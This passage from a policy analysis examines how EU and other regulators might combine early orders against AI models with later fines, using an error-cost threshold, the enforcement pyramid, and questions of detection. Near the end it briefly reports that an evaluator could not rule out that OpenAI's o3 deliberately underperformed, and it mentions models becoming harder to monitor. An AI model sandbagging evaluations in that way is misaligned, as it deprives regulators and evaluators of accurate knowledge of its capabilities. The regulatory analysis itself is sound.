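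| EU: daily penalty over an AI system | From the date set in the decision | 5% of average daily turnover per day, no total limit | None reported |
| California: civil penalty | After a lawsuit by the attorney general | $1m per violation | Duties in force since January 2026 |
| New York: civil penalty | From January 2027 | $1m, then $3m | Not yet in force |
| White House accord | No sanction | None | Auditors due by 31 December 2026 |
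| South Korea: corrective order | After an investigation finds a violation | 30m won for disobeying | Grace period for fines |
| China: refusal or suspension of a service | Before launch | 10m yuan under the Cybersecurity Law | Hundreds of services registered |

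## Combining early orders with later fines

In principle, the AI Office can keep a model off the market within days and fine its provider years later. The AI Act gives little guidance on when to use each power. The Office has to issue an early order before anyone knows for certain whether the model is unsafe, so some orders will be mistakes. It therefore has to decide how sure it needs to be before issuing one.

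### When to act before the facts are settled

American judges face the same problem when someone asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts until trial. The law professor John Leubsdorf argued in 1978 that judges should choose the course likely to do the least irreparable harm. Posner (1986), a federal appeals judge, turned this reasoning into a formula in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, where he had to decide whether a maker of surgical staplers could drop its distributor while the two companies fought over their contract.

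A judge can make two mistakes in such a case: refusing an injunction that the trial later shows was justified, or granting one that was not. Posner multiplied the harm from each mistake by its probability and chose the course with the smaller result. Applied to an AI model, the rule is to order a stop if

p × H > (1 − p) × L

where p is the probability that the deployment is unsafe, H is the harm it would do during the investigation if it is unsafe, and L is the loss from stopping it if it is safe. Rearranging the terms gives a threshold. The regulator should act when p is greater than L ÷ (L + H).

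Suppose an unsafe model would do €10 million of harm a month, and stopping a safe one would cost its developer and users €4 million a month. The regulator should order a stop if it thinks the chance that the model is unsafe is above 4 ÷ 14, or about 29%. At 25%, leaving the model running has an expected cost of €2.5 million a month and stopping it €3 million, so the regulator should wait. At 35%, the costs are €3.5 million and €2.6 million, so it should order a stop. The length of the investigation does not affect the threshold here, because it multiplies both costs equally, but a shorter investigation reduces the loss from either mistake.

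The harm figure has to be net of the model's benefit to users, because they lose a useful service when a regulator stops an unsafe model, just as they do when it stops a safe one. If the €10 million were not net of that benefit, and stopping the model cost €4 million whether or not it was safe, the regulator would need to be 40% sure the model was unsafe to justify stopping it.

Posner also allowed judges to count harm to third parties on either side of the comparison. For AI, third parties would probably bear most of the harm (the victims of a cyberattack, for example) and much of the loss (businesses that had built products on the model, for example). He counted the costs of bankruptcy too, since nobody recovers what a failed company spends on lawyers and accountants. The loss from a mistaken order against a start-up with one product could therefore be many times its monthly revenue.

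A small chance of a very large harm lowers the threshold sharply. The table uses the same example but adds a monthly chance that the model, if unsafe, causes a disaster costing €50 billion.

| Monthly chance of a disaster if the model is unsafe | Expected harm per month if unsafe | Threshold for an order |
|---|---|---|
| None | €10m | 29% |
| 1 in 10,000 | €15m | 21% |
| 1 in 1,000 | €60m | 6% |
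| 1 in 100 | €510m | 0.8% |

Nobody can reliably tell a 1 in 100 chance from a 1 in 10,000 chance for a new model, yet the choice between them moves the threshold from under 1% to 21%. A regulator could justify almost any order by imagining a bad enough disaster. One safeguard is to count only dangers backed by specific evidence, such as a test in which the model broke into a real system. A developer's claim of enormous losses from a short interruption calls for the same caution.

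Lawyers made similar complaints about the original formula. In the Seventh Circuit's *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance*, Judge Will called it "intellectually diverting" and defended the traditional standards. *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure* describes trial judges struggling to use it and calls Posner an intellectual heir of Bentham. Posner had already conceded that judges usually cannot quantify these factors, and he offered the formula as an aid to analysis, not a new legal standard. An AI regulator should also expect no more than an aid to analysis, which shows which facts matter and how much, and requires the regulator to state its assumptions.

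The EU test is different because an interim order also requires an apparent infringement. If a safety evaluation is missing, the infringement could be almost certain even though danger is quite unlikely. A court is unlikely to accept a 6% chance of danger as enough on its own. When only the infringement is clear, a sensible order would require the company to do the evaluation by a fixed date, with a suspension if it misses the deadline.

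The formula also leaves out deterrence. A reputation for early orders discourages violations, which is a reason to act slightly below the threshold, but Stigler's point about convicting the innocent is a reason to stay above it. A regulator probably can't measure either effect well enough to adjust for it.

### Limiting the damage from mistaken orders

Orders should expire unless the regulator renews them. Suppose the regulator starts with a 40% estimate that the model in the first example is unsafe, and a month of tests brings this down to 15%. Under the rule, the regulator should now lift the order, but the official responsible would be blamed if something then went wrong and faces no consequences for leaving the order in place. A renewal date forces somebody to make the decision again. The European Commission set no expiry date for interim orders in its regulation on proceedings against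 model providers.

Expiry dates have drawbacks. A company could answer questions slowly and wait for the order to lapse, although the regulator could pause the countdown while the company owes it information. Renewals also take staff time. If the AI Office had orders against three models and each expired after 30 days, its small team would have to decide on a renewal every ten days on average.

A hearing is another safeguard. American judges may issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side only if specific facts clearly show that immediate and irreparable injury would occur before that side could be heard, according to the rule reproduced in Open Casebook's *Preliminary Injunctions and TROs*. Such an order normally lasts no more than 14 days. A regulator could likewise act at once in an emergency and hear the company within two weeks.

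Partial restrictions are often better than a complete stop. For example, the regulator could make a developer switch off a model's ability to run code on its own, or limit risky functions to customers it has vetted. If such a restriction would prevent 80% of the €10 million monthly harm and cause only a quarter of the €4 million loss, ordering it is worthwhile once the chance that the model is unsafe exceeds 1 ÷ 9, or about 11%. Stopping the model completely would prevent another €2 million of harm but cost another €3 million, which is worthwhile only above 60%. Between 11% and 60%, the partial order is the best choice.

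Combining early orders with later fines depends on finding a restriction that fits the danger. South Korea's suspension of DeepSeek downloads did not fit, because the concern was how the app handled data and existing users could keep using it. Developers usually know better than regulators which functions they can separate, so it makes sense to ask them for proposals. But they also have a reason to propose the restriction that affects their business least, as X did when it limited Grok's image tool to paying subscribers.

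Compensation for mistaken orders is harder to design. The distributor in Posner's case had to post a $5 million bond, and if the injunction turned out to be wrong, the manufacturer could recover up to that amount for losses it could prove. A public authority posts no bond, and under EU case law a company can usually recover damages from an EU institution only for a sufficiently serious breach of the law.

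Compensating companies for mistaken suspensions would help deterrence by keeping compliance worthwhile. A careful company with a 10% chance of a mistaken suspension that costs €40 million bears an expected cost of €4 million despite complying, and compensation would remove that cost. But it would not reduce the loss to society, because customers would still go without the service and taxpayers would pay the company. If the money came from the AI Office's own budget, the office would bear the cost of wrong orders but not the harm from failing to act, so it would probably issue too few orders. Paying from the general EU budget, and only for orders that lacked reasonable evidence when the office made them, would largely avoid this problem.

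### Penalties that support an order

An order needs a penalty for non-compliance, but the AI Act provides daily penalties only for AI systems, not for models. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) asked the Commission to close this gap in its procedural rules. Uuk wrote on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The Commission did not close the gap, and perhaps could not, because such rules cannot add powers that the Act leaves out. Parliament and the member states would probably have to amend Article 101 instead.

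Even the existing daily penalties may be too small to enforce a withdrawal. At the EU's ceiling, a company with a turnover of €10 billion would owe about €1.4 million a day. If its chatbot brings in €5 million a day, keeping it running may still be profitable, depending on its operating costs. The problem is worst for companies that depend on a single product, as many AI developers do. In the United States, a bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced in September 2026 would create an AI Safety Board with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). Over a week, the penalties for one violation could reach $1.75 million, well above California's single penalty of up to $1 million, but the daily amount is only about a twentieth of the chatbot's daily revenue.

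Binding commitments can turn an early order into a lasting change, because a broken commitment is quicker to prove than a new violation. The same was true of broken probation conditions in HOPE's hearings. Under *Article 75b*, the office can reopen a case about an AI system if the facts change materially or the company supplied misleading information. For models, it can also reopen a case if the systemic risk changes significantly.

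The drawback is that companies help to write their own obligations, and a vague promise to "strengthen monitoring" is almost impossible to break. Christoph warns that if early dialogues produce only vague assurances, providers will conclude that the office wants to avoid confrontation. Commitments also end a case without a finding of infringement, so rivals learn less about what the law requires than they would from a decision.

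Large fines are most useful against concealment, partly because early orders make concealment more tempting. Suppose a company discovers a serious flaw, and reporting it would lead to a two-month suspension costing €40 million. If the company says nothing, there is a one in four chance that the regulator finds out, but by then a newer model has replaced this one and a suspension would cost nothing. If the fine for concealment comes three years later and the company discounts at 15% a year, the fine has to exceed about €243 million for reporting to be cheaper. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, it has to exceed about €608 million.

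For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the EU ceiling of €300 million covers only the first of these cases. If a regulator fined ordinary violations near the ceiling, it would have little room to fine companies more for hiding them. This is a good reason to keep fines for promptly reported violations well below the maximum, but high enough to take away the profit from the violation.

The other reason to save large fines for repeat violations is that Blundell and colleagues found that escalating penalties reduced pollution at far lower cost than flat ones. But a developer's first violation could be catastrophic, so a lenient first fine is acceptable only if an order can stop the dangerous conduct in the meantime.

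### The enforcement pyramid

The best-known theory of how to combine sanctions is the enforcement pyramid, which Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). A regulator starts at the broad base with persuasion. If the company does not respond, the regulator moves up through warnings, civil penalties, criminal penalties, licence suspension and finally licence revocation. When the company reforms, the regulator moves back down.

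Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economics* (2005) explains that each level suits a different kind of company. Dialogue works on managers who want to obey the law, penalties on those who weigh the costs and benefits of complying, and incapacitation deals with those who are incompetent or irrational. The regulator usually does not know which kind it faces, so it tries the cheapest and most respectful method first. An inspector might impose no penalty for a first offence but warn that the next one will shut down the production line. If the shutdown follows, the company is more likely to accept it as fair.

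The pyramid is also meant to save money. If a company knows that a regulator can and will escalate to the harshest sanctions, it has a reason to fix the problem while the response is still mild, and the regulator rarely has to carry out its threats. Kleiman's model of concentrated enforcement follows the same logic. Braithwaite also cites a study of MBA students by Paternoster and Simpson, in which personal moral codes predicted intentions to commit corporate crime better than calculations about sanctions did. This gives some support to appealing to ethics first, although the students were answering questions and weren't under commercial pressure, such as a launch date.

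There is little evidence that the sequence itself works. Braithwaite, in *responsive regulation*, lists the review by Schell-Busey and colleagues among the publications that show the approach is effective. But that review found that mixtures of tools reduce offending, which doesn't show that regulators should begin with the mildest. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, suggests that practitioners like the pyramid because it endorses their professional autonomy, so its popularity with regulators is weak evidence that it works.

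Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, collect a long list of objections. Several apply to AI:

- **Catastrophic risks.** Climbing step by step may take too long when one failure could be disastrous, and the regulator may have to start near the top.
- **Competition.** Companies often respond more to their rivals and the culture of their industry than to the regulator, so persuasion may have little effect on a developer in a race.
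- **Sanctions too large to use.** A threat to revoke a major utility's licence is not credible, and neither may be a threat to withdraw a model that millions of people use at work.
- **Mixed messages.** When several regulators supervise the same company, it may not know whose warnings to take seriously. A chatbot provider in Europe answers to data protection, competition and AI authorities.
- **Unequal treatment.** The legal scholar Karen Yeung objects that a cooperative company can do widespread harm and escape lightly while an uncooperative one pays heavily for a minor breach.

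The AI Office deals with a small number of providers that release models several times a year. This weakens another objection, that regulators and companies may interact too rarely for escalation to work.

Braithwaite considered the risk of catastrophe and would still start with dialogue when a nuclear plant had broken safety rules, unless there were compelling reasons not to. Starting with dialogue by default is risky for AI, because a plant's operator usually has one site that inspectors already know, while a developer can release a new model to millions of users within hours.

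Regulators should separate two decisions that the pyramid combines. They should use the error-cost rule to decide whether to restrict a model, based on how dangerous it is now, and something like the pyramid to decide the punishment, based on how the company has behaved. A cooperative developer with a dangerous model could then receive an immediate order and no fine, while an evasive one whose model turned out to be harmless could receive a fine and no order. This also deals with much of Yeung's objection, because cooperation would no longer protect a dangerous product. It would not help if the regulator were unwilling to issue the order.

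### What the parties want

In November 2026 three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter asking EU leaders to have the AI Office follow its information requests with evaluations, market removal and fines. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined the letter (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Future of Life Institute's earlier submission supported interim orders but asked that the Commission be allowed to use them after opening proceedings as well as before. It called limiting them to the period before proceedings arbitrary, which seems right, since a danger can become apparent in the middle of a case.

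The Commission prefers dialogue but has become more willing to mention its other powers. On 11 September 2026, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that providers should "get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A public threat like this takes little effort and may speed up a dialogue, but it will carry less weight if the Commission issues no order after another serious incident.

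Companies' main objections concern due process. CCIA Europe (2026), a technology industry association, asked the Commission to delete interim orders from the draft rules, arguing that the AI Act allows them only for AI systems, not models. It also argued that providers would have no right to be heard first, and that stopping a model could disrupt many other products built on it. If the Commission kept the power, CCIA Europe wanted it to need evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk before issuing an order.

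The objection about hearings is strong, and the final rules still do not mention a hearing before an interim order. But "direct and immediate" is a better test for whether to skip the hearing than for whether to issue an order. A model that steadily helped fraudsters might never pose an immediate danger but could still do great harm during a two-year investigation.

CCIA Europe also called interim orders potentially unworkable for open-source models, which is largely true once copies are in circulation. Under the error-cost rule, however, this is a reason to act earlier. If a regulator waits while a company publishes a model's weights, the public is exposed to harm for as long as anyone keeps a copy, so H is no longer limited to the investigation period. A regulator with serious doubts about an open model should act before release or concentrate on something else.

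The Commission compromised between the two sides. It kept interim orders but limited them to the period before proceedings. It raised the minimum time for replying to preliminary findings from 14 days to 21, while CCIA Europe had wanted four weeks. It also let providers raise concerns about the independence of outside evaluators.

Companies also worry about innovation more broadly. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reports that in July 2025 nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies asked for a two-year pause in parts of the AI Act and warned that unclear rules threatened Europe's competitiveness. Lost innovation is part of L, the loss from stopping a safe model. It is a reason to keep orders precise, short and partial, and to publish the grounds for each one so that other developers can tell what to avoid. It is a much weaker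 reason to have no orders, because the regulator would then have to rely on larger fines.

Some scholars would have regulators decide earlier, before a model is trained. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that only developers who submit to oversight may train potentially risky frontier systems, and that access to the newest AI chips could depend on taking part. Such licensing would give the regulator a threat as strong as the one California used against Cruise, and developers could not lawfully train a risky model without the regulator's knowledge.

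Licensing makes every safe model wait for review. If one in twenty new models were unsafe, an unexamined model would have a 5% chance of being unsafe. That is well below the 29% threshold in the basic example, so the error-cost rule would not justify holding the model back. With a 1 in 1,000 monthly chance of a €50 billion disaster, the threshold is 6% and review would almost be justified. Licensing therefore makes sense for the few systems that could plausibly cause a disaster, and requiring notice before release would give the regulator much of the same information about the others.

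Liability would let victims sue after the harm, which would compensate them and give them a reason to look for violations. But lawsuits are slow, and a developer cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against using tort liability (the law of compensation for harm) to control frontier developers, though it accepts that any sound system must make them bear at least some of the harm they cause. It also warns that rules aimed only at misuse would leave developers with little duty to prevent harm. Liability could supplement fines, but it would not replace early orders.

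### Finding violations

Orders and fines have no effect on a violation that nobody discovers. The table shows how large a fine three years later has to be to deter the company in the earlier example, which gains €20 million a month from a shortcut for a year.

| Chance of being caught | Fine needed without an order | Fine needed with an order at month two |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €3.65bn | €3.35bn |
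| 50% | €730m | €426m |
| 90% | €406m | €101m |

The prospect of an early order reduces the fine needed for deterrence by only 8% when the regulator catches one violation in ten, but by three-quarters when it catches nine in ten. Together, better detection and early orders bring the necessary fine within the range that regulators impose.

The AI Office is starting from a weak position because it depends heavily on the companies' own accounts of incidents. According to Uuk's summary of a report by Rapporteur, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It had to ask these basic questions months after the events. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

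Baldwin and Black describe the danger of relying on such accounts. English fisheries inspectors could check only a small share of boats and landings, so the quota system depended on catches that crews reported themselves, and crews under-reported extensively. Nobody could tell how many violations went undetected, so the authorities could not judge whether their enforcement worked. AI developers are far easier to find than fishing boats, but what happens inside a developer's systems before release may be just as hard to see.

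Independent checks would help. The open letter of November 2026 asked the EU to verify providers' claims about computing power and evaluation results. Uuk notes that METR, which tests advanced models, said its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 could not rule out that the model had deliberately underperformed. METR also had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results. The Future of Life Institute therefore wants evaluators to examine models both with and without their safeguards. Testing the finished product shows how well the safeguards hold, but little about what the model could do if someone removed them.

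CCIA Europe replied that such deep access puts trade secrets at risk, and that switching off logs during an evaluation conflicts with providers' duty to keep their models secure. It suggested controlled evaluation environments that keep the logs. That compromise is reasonable if the company cannot read the logs until the evaluation is over. The final rules allow the Commission to have logging disabled only as far as needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality.

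Businesses that build on a model are another source of information, since they may notice faults before inspectors do. But they depend on the provider, which could respond to a complaint by cutting off their access or raising their prices. The Future of Life Institute asked the Commission to keep complainants' identities confidential by default, but the final rules contain no specific provision on this. Adding one would take little effort, though a provider with few customers might still guess who had complained.

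Employees know the most about unsafe deployments. Braithwaite suggests that when the authorities fail to prosecute, a whistleblower should be able to do so and keep 25% of the penalty. A €300 million fine would bring the whistleblower €75 million, enough to outweigh losing a career at an AI company. But the whistleblower would have to wait years for the money, and an early order that prevented the harm might leave no fine to share. A fixed reward, paid when a tip leads to an order, would give employees a reason to speak up while the regulator can still stop the model.
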